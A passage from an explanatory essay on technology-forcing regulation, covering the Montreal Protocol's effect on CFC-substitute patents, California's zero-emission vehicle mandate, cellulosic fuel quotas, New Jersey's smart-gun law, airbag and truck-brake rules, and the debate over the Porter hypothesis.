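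Members also have to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The technology panel and its committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. In 1989 the first technology panel reported that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000, and the next year members agreed on a full ban. Parson gives the panels much of the credit for the treaty's progress, partly because their engineers solved technical problems together while writing the reports.

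The panel doesn't set the schedule. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, panel member Woodcock called the panel's advice policy-neutral at a meeting in July 2026. But Woodcock added that delays in regulatory decisions could affect which alternatives were available. So a panel that reports only on existing options may be too cautious, since some options will appear only after the rule is adopted.

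Once the ban applied, a government could still ask for an essential-use exemption. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and that no acceptable and affordable alternative existed. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, because changing the propellant meant testing the medicine again. The search for a replacement continued despite the exemption. In Dugoua's data, the most frequently cited patent is for an aerosol that combines the asthma drug salbutamol with HFC-134a, a CFC substitute.

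The adjustment procedure, regular reviews and exemptions let the rule change as the technology changed. Other parts of the treaty led countries to join and stay. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened to ban trade in products made with them. A country that refused to join would therefore have lost some of its export markets. Developing countries received a grace period before their cuts began and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change.

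In November 2026 members agreed on a 2027–2029 budget of $695 million for the fund, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This was about half of what the technology panel thought necessary, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives as between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion.

### Patents and papers on substitutes

To find out whether the treaty had increased research on substitutes, Dugoua began with 14 chemicals that scientists and industry experts had considered the best candidates. All were HCFCs or hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which resemble CFCs but have less chlorine or none. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had known about such molecules for decades, but companies lacked a cheap way to make most of them in bulk, evidence that they were safe, and equipment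 designed to use them.

Dugoua searched American patents and a large collection of scientific journals for the names of these chemicals and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The comparison group came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, a class of industrial chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde. These have similar industrial uses but no connection with the ozone layer. Dugoua chose the 28 whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987, and estimated:

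effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised research on industrial chemicals in general. Dugoua also controlled for the documents' subjects. From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected, an increase of almost 400 percent over the 5.4 a year before the treaty. The number of articles rose by more than 500 percent.

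Many patents name several substitutes, so those figures count them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 chemicals as a single group and compared it with a weighted mix of pollutants that had matched the group's history up to 1985. These safer estimates are still large, at 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, or increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

The study's list of 14 chemicals has two weaknesses. Twelve of the chemicals came from a report published in December 1988, more than a year after the treaty, and chemicals that looked promising by then would probably show some increase after 1987 even if the treaty had no effect. But few other chemicals were viable candidates, so this is unlikely to explain most of the result. The list also omits replacements that did not use such chemicals, so in this respect the study understates how much innovation there was. Electronics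 companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based products, or changed the soldering so that the boards did not need cleaning.

Dugoua's estimate also can't separate the effect of signing the treaty from the effects of what followed. It includes the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that implemented them, and the years after 1987 also brought new scientific findings and DuPont's announcement. Consumer pressure is a less likely explanation, since patents rose about as much for substitutes that had no use in consumer products.

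### Was industry already prepared to switch?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" and that the treaty was largely in their interest. Scott Barrett's economic theory of environmental treaties similarly predicts that countries will agree only when cooperation is cheap, in which case a treaty changes little.

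Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after the 1987 treaty, and the rise first became statistically significant in 1989. If companies had been keeping finished inventions secret, they should have hurried to patent them once the treaty made them valuable. Parson noted that secrets were hard to keep in this industry, and several competitors were working on the same chemicals. A hidden breakthrough therefore seems unlikely, especially since producers had dropped research around 1981.

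Benedick took the opposite view from Sunstein, writing that the treaty was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible." Dugoua points out that Benedick supported this claim only with news articles, and the patent data are better evidence for it.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*, that DuPont stood to profit from a ban on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity and brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue. The substitutes would sell for more and were harder to make, which favoured a company with a large research budget. An international treaty, unlike an American law, would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

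This convincingly explains why DuPont stopped resisting, but it doesn't show that the treaty was unnecessary. The profit depended on the ban, because few customers would pay several times as much for the same cooling while CFCs were still on sale. Suppliers of catalytic converters had a similar interest in strict car emission limits, but the biggest seller of CFCs could also expect to be a leading seller of their substitutes, which made a strict rule much easier to agree on.

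Dugoua's explanation combines the two views. On this account, the 1987 targets reflected what companies thought they could achieve if they invested enough in research, so companies only expected the costs to be low. Industry was fairly well prepared for those targets, but later cuts depended on the research they prompted. That research made further cuts cheaper, and governments could agree on them at the next meeting.

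### Substitutes that warmed the climate

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but many warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so the switch was still an improvement. But by 2016 HFC use was rising by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and more people were buying cooling equipment.

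Members could not use the adjustment procedure for HFCs, because the treaty did not cover them. They had to negotiate an amendment, which took seven years and ended in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The Kigali Amendment requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Developing countries must cut them by 80 percent by 2045 or 85 percent by 2047, depending on their group. The Ozone Secretariat projects that this will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all members have met their first targets. allAfrica reported that 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by 18 November 2026.

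HFCs are also the most likely case of lock-in. In 1993 a German company began selling refrigerators cooled with isobutane, a hydrocarbon that does no harm to the ozone layer and very little to the climate. Because isobutane is flammable, EPA, which must approve CFC substitutes in the United States, did not allow it in new household refrigerators until 2011. A rule therefore kept a better method, already in use elsewhere, off the American market, as the ossification claim predicts. But that rule was the American approval list. The Protocol let countries choose isobutane, although it gave companies no reason to prefer it to HFCs, since both counted as zero for ozone depletion.

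### Exemptions and illegal production

Exemptions lasted much longer for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but they could ask for critical-use exemptions, partly on the grounds that a ban would disrupt the market. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions worth more than a third of its 1991 consumption, for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. China had until 2015, but exemptions for growing ginger in effect postponed that deadline to 2019, according to *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks*, a study of air in a Sichuan city. Fumigating goods for quarantine or before shipping is exempt altogether. The Ozone Secretariat lists a report on countries' requests for critical uses from as late as 2024.

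Some companies broke the rules. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. A second team, led by Matthew Rigby, traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese government took action. Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air, since it did not appear in the production records on which the treaty relies.

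A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements still do not match what countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, members asked the scientific panel for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

### The ozone layer and compliance in 2026

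According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

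The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down fastest. Ozone concentrations were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

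Countries sometimes miss their obligations, and in November 2025 members adopted nine decisions from the committee that handles such cases, according to IISD (2025). The treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products is a larger problem. Negotiators allowed it because they expected feedstock use to decline and very little to escape. An April 2026 study, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escaped, compared with the 0.5 percent originally assumed. At that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes would recover about seven years late. Members discussed feedstocks at the 2025 meeting but could not agree on what to do.

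## When has technology-forcing failed, or taken decades?

The catalytic converter and the replacement of CFCs are the usual evidence that a demanding rule can produce new technology. Other demanding rules produced little new technology, or produced it decades after the deadline.

| Rule | Requirement | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's zero-emission mandate, 1990 | 2% of sales from 1998, 10% from 2003 | 10% reached around 2021 | Batteries were too expensive and stored too little |
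| Federal cellulosic fuel quotas, 2007 | 100 million gallons in 2010, 16 billion in 2022 | None in 2010, under 1 billion in 2022 | The technology didn't work at scale, and the penalty fell on buyers |
| New Jersey's handgun law, 2002 | Only personalised handguns, about three years after one went on sale | Never took effect; replaced in 2019 | The first sale would trigger the mandate |
| Federal airbag rule, 1970 | Automatic protection in front seats by July 1973 | Airbags in all new cars from the 1998 models | Repeated delays and reversals |
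| Federal truck brake rule, 1971 | Short stops without locked wheels, from 1975 | Struck down in 1978, new rule in 1995 | Unreliable electronics |

### California's electric car quotas

In 1988 the Los Angeles region had 176 days with ozone above the federal standard. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, decided that ordinary limits on petrol cars would not be enough. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) describes a widespread belief at the time, shared by the industry, that the state would have to move to new fuels. A study partly funded by an electric utility reported that demonstration batteries could take a car up to 122 miles, but warned that such cars would be slower and would suit households that already had another car. In January 1990 General Motors showed an electric prototype, the Impact.

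CARB adopted the mandate that September. At least 2 percent of each large company's new cars and small trucks had to produce no tailpipe pollution in the 1998 to 2000 model years, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. The quotas initially applied to seven carmakers. A company could bank credits for later years, buy them from a competitor or pay $5,000 for each missing car. A company that sold no electric vehicles and chose to pay would owe $100 for every vehicle it sold in 1998, and $500 from 2003. According to Collantes and Sperling, nobody saw the mandate as a dramatic step at the time, because it was a small part of a large package.

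The mandate was formally a performance standard, but in 1990 only battery-powered cars could meet it. It was also much harder to satisfy than the 1970 tailpipe limits, because carmakers had to find buyers who would choose an electric car over the petrol cars in the same showroom. Every new car had to meet the 1970 limits, so buyers who disliked catalytic converters had no alternative.

CARB began to retreat before the first deadline. In 1996 it suspended the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent quota for 2003 (CARB, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*). In return, the seven carmakers promised to build and sell some electric cars. General Motors began leasing its EV1 that year. In November 1998 the board started giving partial credit to cars with tailpipe emissions (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*, 1999).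 Large companies could now meet up to six of the ten percentage points with very clean petrol cars. By October 2001 the board had also cut the remaining 4 percent to 2 percent of sales (WardsAuto, *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers*, 2001). Carmakers sued anyway, and in 2003 CARB let them comply by building small numbers of hydrogen fuel-cell cars instead. General Motors took back its EV1s and crushed most of them.

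Hart calls the mandate a good example of overreach that led to ten years of lobbying and litigation but few new vehicles. In a study published by the Public Policy Institute of California, Louise Bedsworth and Margaret Taylor blame both the original target and the retreat from it. They say the state tied its goals to one very advanced technology and overestimated how soon it would be ready. They add that the repeated changes then left companies unsure of future demand, which may have slowed innovation.

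*Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) supports a more favourable reading. It followed carmakers' patents, sales and political activity from 1990 to 2013 and found that companies gradually moved from defending their existing business towards developing new products. The concessions also rewarded some useful engineering. Honda's 2003 Civic Hybrid was the first hybrid to qualify for one of the partial-credit categories, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026).

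### What the credits were worth to Tesla

CARB rebuilt the mandate in 2012 as a credit system with rising targets through 2025. From the 2018 model year, a battery-powered car earned credits according to its range in miles on a city driving test:

credits = 0.5 + 0.01 × range, up to a maximum of 4

An electric car with a 100-mile range earned 1.5 credits, and one with a range of 350 miles or more earned 4. By 2025, a company needed credits equal to 22 percent of its sales. It could meet that target if 14.7 percent of its sales were 100-mile cars, or if 5.5 percent were 350-mile cars. This rewarded better batteries, but it also meant the rule required far fewer electric cars than 22 percent of sales.

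Credits mattered most to Tesla, which made only electric cars. In early 2013 it reported its first quarterly profit, of $11.2 million. Tesla's *First Quarter 2013 Shareholder Letter* (2013) reports that it sold about $68 million of zero-emission credits to other carmakers that quarter, or 12 percent of its revenue. Without the credits, and with everything else unchanged, it would have lost about $57 million, and its gross margin would have been about 6 percent instead of 17. Tesla expected credit income to fall sharply and aimed to reach a 25 percent margin without it by the end of the year.

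So the mandate did help an electric carmaker through a difficult period, with money from competitors that had not built enough electric cars. But this happened 23 years after CARB adopted the rule in 1990, when the carmaker didn't yet exist.

### Would electric cars have arrived anyway?

Zero-emission vehicles made up a quarter of new car sales in California by 2023, according to CARB, which includes plug-in hybrids in its count. The share was 29.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Daily Bruin, 2025), though buyers were rushing to claim a federal tax credit before it expired. The mandate eventually succeeds if the test is whether firms changed their technique in the field and at scale.

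Showing that the mandate caused the change is much harder. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, and demand for laptops and phones paid for much of their early improvement. Tesla's first cars ran on thousands of small cells of the type used in laptops. The average price of a battery pack fell by roughly 90 percent between 2010 and the mid-2020s. Much of the later decline came from Chinese manufacturers, which had their own government's support. China subsidised electric car purchases for more than a decade and now accounts for more than half of world electric car sales.

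Without California's mandate, batteries would still have become much cheaper, and China would still have had reasons to want electric cars, including oil imports and smog. But China partly modelled its 2017 system of quotas and tradable credits on California's, so some of the mandate's influence may have been indirect. The mandate probably brought electric cars to American buyers somewhat earlier and helped Tesla survive, but there is little reason to credit it with cheaper batteries. There is even less evidence that it locked in old technology, since petrol cars would have faced less pressure without it.

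### The waiver in 2026

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission limits for new vehicles, but EPA can waive the ban for California. The court opinion *California v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* traces this exception to the state's roughly ten-year lead over the federal government in controlling air pollution. Other states may copy California's rules. The waiver lets one state try something ambitious, but it also makes the state's targets depend on who runs the federal government. EPA revoked the waiver for the mandate in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

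In 2022 CARB approved Advanced Clean Cars II, under which all new cars and light trucks sold in California would have to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids by 2035. EPA published its waiver in January 2025, and the following month, under a new administration, it sent the waiver to Congress. Congress cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a recent regulation by a simple majority, and the president signed the resolution in June 2025. California argues in a pending lawsuit that a waiver is not a regulation and that Congress had no power to cancel it this way.

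The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, told CARB in a letter, *Emergency Regulations* (2025), that the older sales quotas ended with the 2025 model year. Two oil industry groups, WSPA and AFPM, accuse CARB of improperly extending the older zero-emission standards past that date. CARB announced in 2026 that its earlier emission rules would stay in place and that companies could follow Advanced Clean Cars II voluntarily. But it had warned that companies certifying cars only to the earlier limits risked enforcement later. The Alliance complained that this left carmakers with no secure option, because federal law barred the state from enforcing the only rules that CARB treated as safe to follow.

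In June 2026 EPA tried to go further by sending Congress four more California waivers, including one it had granted in 2009. On 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the attempt (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*). Howell wrote that EPA was asking the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" by calling the waivers rules while ignoring the consequences. On 4 November senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers.

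A carmaker planning its 2030 models therefore can't tell whether California will have a sales quota. Carmakers faced similar uncertainty under the original mandate, though in the 1990s it came mostly from CARB's own retreats.

### Fuel that nobody made

Cellulosic fuel comes from the tough parts of plants, such as corn stalks, grass and wood. Distillers can easily ferment the starch in corn kernels, but they must first break cellulose down into sugars, which is slow and expensive. In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress tried to create an industry by requiring fuel suppliers, mainly refiners, to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022.

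The law also required EPA to lower each year's quota if it projected that less fuel would be available. EPA cut the 2012 quota from 500 million gallons to 8.65 million, but producers made only about 20,000 gallons of qualifying fuel that year, after making none in 2010 or 2011. Refiners still had to buy credits from EPA to cover the missing fuel, and they paid nearly $7 million for 2011.

The refiners' trade association sued. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* that the agency had deliberately set its projection of cellulosic fuel production too high to encourage the industry to grow, when the law called for a neutral estimate. EPA had defended itself partly by pointing to earlier technology-forcing rules. The judges replied that those rules put pressure on companies that could develop the technology, whereas this one penalised refiners, who were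 the fuel producers' customers, for the producers' failures.

Refiners were somewhat less helpless than this suggests. Carmakers also relied on suppliers for catalytic converters, and several oil companies had invested in cellulosic projects. But carmakers risked losing the right to sell cars if they couldn't get a working converter, while refiners that couldn't get cellulosic fuel paid a modest fee, and their quota fell to match the shortage. The adjustment even gave refiners a reason not to help, because more production would raise the next year's quota.

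The technology also worked less well than expected, as straw and stalks jammed machinery, and the financial crisis made investors cautious. In 2014 EPA ruled that biogas from landfills could count as cellulosic fuel, and reported volumes rose quickly. For 2022 the agency set a quota of 630 million gallons, about 4 percent of the original target, and biogas supplied nearly all of it. Landfill operators had been collecting this gas for decades, so a change of definition accounted for much of the apparent progress, just as classifying minivans as light trucks helped carmakers improve their fuel economy averages.

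### A mandate that the first sale would trigger

A personalised handgun fires only for an authorised user, identified by a fingerprint or a signal from something the user wears. Supporters hope that such guns will prevent accidents with children and make stolen guns useless. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to require them once they existed. Dealers in the state would have to stop selling all other new handguns to the public about three years after the state's attorney general found that a personalised handgun was on sale anywhere in the United States.

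The law was meant to avoid the guesswork of a fixed deadline. Unlike the 1990 mandate, it could not require something that nobody knew how to make. But a single sale in another state could restrict every gun buyer in New Jersey, which gave people who would otherwise have ignored a novelty pistol a strong reason to keep it out of the shops.

In 2014 a German company, Armatix, tried to sell the iP1, a small-calibre pistol that worked only near a matching watch. A gun shop in California denied any connection with it after an outcry from gun owners. A dealer in Maryland, Andy Raymond, offered to sell it but backed down within a day or so after receiving death threats. Later that year New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the iP1 didn't meet the state's legal definition anyway, because anybody could fire it if the watch was close enough.

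The law was one of several obstacles. In 2000, two years before New Jersey passed it, gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson after the company signed an agreement with the federal government that included developing smart guns. The iP1 was also expensive, at about $1,800 with its watch, and many buyers doubted that it would work in an emergency. Still, a dealer wanted to sell it, and the threat of a mandate helped keep it off the shelf. This is unusually direct evidence of a binding rule holding back a new technology, even though the law never took effect.

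The law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, eventually agreed that it had become counterproductive. In 2019 New Jersey replaced it with a law that requires dealers to stock at least one personalised model once a state commission has approved one, and lets them keep selling other handguns.

### Airbags and truck brakes

Around 1970 most American cars had seat belts, but only 25 to 30 percent of motorists wore them. NHTSA therefore required protection that worked without any action by the occupant, in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats a year later. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, explain that this was one of the first American car safety rules to require a result instead of specific equipment. A dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall had to come through a 30-mph crash into a barrier without certain injuries, though everyone understood that the government wanted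 airbags.

Chrysler and other carmakers sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* that NHTSA could require technology that companies had not yet developed. But the court sent the rule back because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results.

NHTSA then allowed an alternative that kept a car from starting until the front occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. The government ordered automatic protection again in 1977 and cancelled the order in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, remarking that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag." A 1984 rule phased in automatic protection but let carmakers use automatic seat belts instead of airbags. Congress finally required airbags in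 all new cars from the 1998 model year.

Lee and colleagues treat airbags and emission controls as close to a natural experiment, because the same companies faced demanding rules from two new agencies at about the same time. They cite a 2002 study by David Gerard and Lester Lave, who argued that carmakers took EPA more seriously because it needed an act of Congress to delay its limits, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own. This slightly overstates the contrast, since EPA granted delays in 1973 and 1975, but the law allowed it only limited suspensions, and carmakers had to persuade Congress to allow any further delay. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treated the technology as a "black box." Both devices had reached the market by 1975, but they may not have been equally ready for every car.

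The test also made early airbags more dangerous for smaller occupants. To protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, the airbags had to inflate with great force, and they killed some children and small adults in minor crashes. NHTSA has attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before it revised the test in the late 1990s. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but a performance standard with a single kind of dummy gave engineers too little reason to design for people of other sizes.

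Technology-forcing failed more quickly with truck brakes. NHTSA's 1971 rule required heavy trucks to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels, which in practice meant fitting electronic antilock systems. When the rule took effect in 1975, truckers reported that the electronics failed on the road, sometimes leaving them without proper brakes. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), another federal appeals court struck down the stopping-distance and antilock requirements because the agency had not shown that the systems would work reliably in everyday use. NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until 1995, when the technology was far more mature.

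The court's demand was reasonable, because forcing a new device into use is much riskier when people's safety depends on it. An early catalytic converter that failed would let out more pollution, while a truck brake that failed could kill somebody immediately.

### From rules to recalls

In their 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that after these defeats NHTSA shifted its main method from setting standards to recalls, in which it orders a company to repair cars with a defect. It had issued most of its important standards by the mid-1970s.

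Mashaw and Harfst attribute the agency's shift from rules to recalls largely to the courts. Judges wanted detailed evidence for a new rule, including evidence about devices that hardly anyone had used yet. In a recall case, the agency mainly had to show that parts were failing in cars already on the road, and it usually won. But a recall only makes a car as safe as its design intended, and can't make companies develop something better. Mashaw and Harfst found little evidence that recalls had made driving much safer.

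This is good evidence for procedural ossification, because the agency kept its legal power to force technology but largely stopped using it. The courts were only partly responsible. Voters' anger over the starter interlock made Congress wary of ambitious rules, and in 1974 Congress also strengthened the recall programme by making carmakers pay for repairs. The history gives much less support to the claim that rules lock in techniques. Carmakers were free to fit airbags throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but few did so on a large scale until the late 1980s. In this case, the older technique stayed in place because there was no binding rule.

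### Which cases people remember

Lee and colleagues write that technology-forcing rules are generally acknowledged to drive innovation, citing sulphur scrubbers, car emission controls and the replacement of CFCs. The same few cases appear throughout the literature. They are good cases, but scholars chose them for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. A successful rule leaves behind a product, patents and engineers willing to be interviewed. There is much less to study when an agency quietly drops a requirement that nobody can meet.

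The failures that people remember are also unusual. California's zero-emission mandate and the airbag rule are famous partly because the technology eventually arrived, and because both led to long public fights. Both rules, like tailpipe limits and fuel economy standards, involve carmakers selling in the United States, so these cases partly reflect how one industry responds to regulation.

To measure how often technology forcing succeeds, researchers would need a list of every such rule, compiled without regard to results. Case studies can't provide that, and neither can Hart's review, which relies on the cases researchers chose to study. They would also have to decide when to judge each rule. California's zero-emission mandate looked like a clear failure in 2003, the deadline for reaching 10 percent, and like a partial success twenty years later.

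## What did Porter argue, and why did economists object?

In most of the cases so far, the cleaner technology cost its buyers money. Drivers paid for catalytic converters and utilities paid for scrubbers, largely for other people's benefit. Michael Porter argued that regulated companies could often end up better off. Porter's one-page essay "America's Green Strategy", published in *Scientific American* in April 1991, claimed that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Many of Porter's colleagues thought the idea was ridiculous, according to Pacific Standard's *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?*. Four years later, Porter and van der Linde (1995) replied to the critics with a full defence in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*.

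### How a rule could raise profits

Most economists thought the claim was wrong almost by definition. Suppose a company has chosen the most profitable of all the methods open to it. A rule takes some of those methods away, and the best method left can't be better than the best on the full list:

highest profit with the rule ≤ highest profit without it

Economists objected that if a cleaner method were also more profitable, the company would already be using it. They compare such a method to a $10 bill on the ground, which somebody else would already have picked up.

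Porter and van der Linde rejected the assumption that companies know all their options and have already chosen the best. Technology keeps changing, managers have limited time and information, and a choice that suits a manager may not suit the company. One chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. In EPA's Green Lights programme, companies agreed to look for ways to save electricity, and nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years. Because the programme was voluntary, it is good evidence that companies overlook savings, but not that they need a binding rule to find them.

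A rule can help by drawing attention to waste. Pollution is often material that a company bought but did not use, so a company that has to measure or cut its discharges may discover that it is wasting money. A rule also makes it more certain that cleaner equipment will be worth having, pressures managers who would rather change nothing, and prevents competitors from gaining an advantage by delaying.

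Porter and van der Linde expected strict rules to work better than mild ones. A company can meet a mild limit by treating its waste at the end of the process, but a strict limit may force it to redesign the process itself, which is where the larger savings are. The net cost of a rule could therefore fall as the rule gets stricter.

The car industry only partly fits this account, because most carmakers met even the strict limits that followed the 1970 Clean Air Act by adding a catalytic converter instead of redesigning the engine.

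### Innovation offsets at Dow, Robbins and 3M

Porter and van der Linde used the term "innovation offsets" for gains that reduce the cost of complying with regulation. Some come from a better product and others from a cheaper process.

Their most striking example is Dow Chemical. The company used caustic soda to clean hydrochloric gas and stored the resulting wastewater in evaporation ponds, until regulators required it to close some of the ponds. Dow then began washing the gas with water before using caustic soda, which let it use less caustic soda and reuse part of the waste as a raw material. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, so it paid for itself in under six weeks.

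The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its discharge permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purifies and reuses the water from its plating line, when a conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. The system saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years, even without counting the avoided cost of the treatment plant. The purified water was also cleaner than city water, which improved the plating.

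A 3M plant, for example, spent $60,000 to replace a solvent with water when coating tablets. This saved $15,000 a year in solvent and made $180,000 of pollution control equipment unnecessary. But if 3M needed that equipment only because of regulation, the $180,000 is a saving on the cost of complying, not a profit the company had overlooked. Without regulation, the change would have taken four years to pay for itself, and a company could reasonably have had better uses for the money.

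### Early movers

Companies can also gain by solving a problem before their foreign competitors have to. Porter and van der Linde cite Cummins, an American engine maker that developed low-emission diesels in response to American rules and then gained market share abroad. Scandinavian firms similarly did well selling bleaching equipment to paper mills in other countries.

This works only if other countries later adopt similar rules. Porter and van der Linde admit that American expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites is worth little abroad if no other country requires the same kind of work. The gain may also go to a different company from the one that bears the cost. The Scandinavian paper mills had to clean up, but their equipment suppliers won the export orders, much as Johnson Matthey and Engelhard profited from limits on car exhaust.

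### What a good rule looks like

Porter and van der Linde did not claim that every strict rule pays for itself. They thought a good rule should set a goal and leave the method to industry, encourage continuous improvement, and minimize uncertainty. For example, they wanted regulators to promise to keep a standard in place for about five years, and to set American rules slightly ahead of other countries' but not so far ahead that companies innovate in the wrong direction.

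They were nearly as critical of conventional regulation as the people who warn about ossification. In their view, writing a "best" technology into law "almost guarantees that innovation will not occur". They preferred emission limits but thought that even these "tend to freeze a status quo" until regulators issue new limits, because a company gains nothing by cutting emissions further. They therefore recommended taxes and tradable permits where possible. Anyone who cites Porter to show that binding rules in general promote innovation is leaving out these criticisms.

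Porter and van der Linde were too hard on some existing rules. They named catalysts and scrubbers as technologies that regulators had prescribed, but the 1970 Clean Air Act did not require a catalyst, and scrubbers kept improving even after regulators required them in new coal plants in 1979.

The conditions also make the hypothesis hard to refute. If a rule turns out to be expensive, a supporter can reply that it was badly designed. The economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné made this point in The Environmental Forum's *The Porter Hypothesis* (1999), a collection of short opinions. He noted that research can only study the rules governments have adopted, and that these are rarely the kind Porter recommended.

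### The economists' reply

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered Porter and van der Linde in the same journal issue. They agreed that rules sometimes lead to savings but considered these special cases. They argued that a profit-seeking company would normally have found such savings already, and saw no reason to expect regulators to find many that it had missed.

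An earlier reply, Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, explains why a missed saving need not be a mistake. Looking for improvements costs money, so a sensible company stops when it expects further searching to cost more than it will save. If finding a $10 bill costs $15, it is better to leave it on the ground. A rule that forces the company to keep looking will sometimes turn up something valuable, but its cost includes the searches that find nothing. Boyd (1998), in *Searching for the Profit in Pollution Prevention*, examined projects that looked attractive on paper, including one that Dow did not pursue. Dow's reasons included technical and regulatory uncertainty, which are sensible reasons to wait.

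Palmer and colleagues also objected to the choice of examples. With hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, it would be surprising if none had benefited. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited said that environmental protection was still "a significant net cost". Dow's $2.4 million was real, but it came from one project at a company with many other environmental expenses. Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that case studies prove little about companies in general, and mentioned in a footnote that another of their successes, a Ciba-Geigy dye plant that saved $740,000 a year, later closed.

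David Popp, who studied scrubber patents, showed in a 2005 simulation how both sides could be right about the facts. Research is uncertain, and a few projects succeed far more than the rest. Wagner (2006), in *The Porter hypothesis and the role of innovation*, reports that companies in the simulation were more profitable after regulation in 8 to 24 percent of runs. Someone looking for success stories would find plenty, even though regulation cost companies money on average.

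The critics' most important evidence was the national total of costs and offsets. According to the Commerce Department, the United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992 and recovered less than $2 billion in offsets. Porter and van der Linde argued that such data leave out many of the benefits of innovation, such as better products and fewer production stoppages. This is a reasonable complaint, but even if the true offsets were ten times the official figure, they would cover less than a fifth of the cost.

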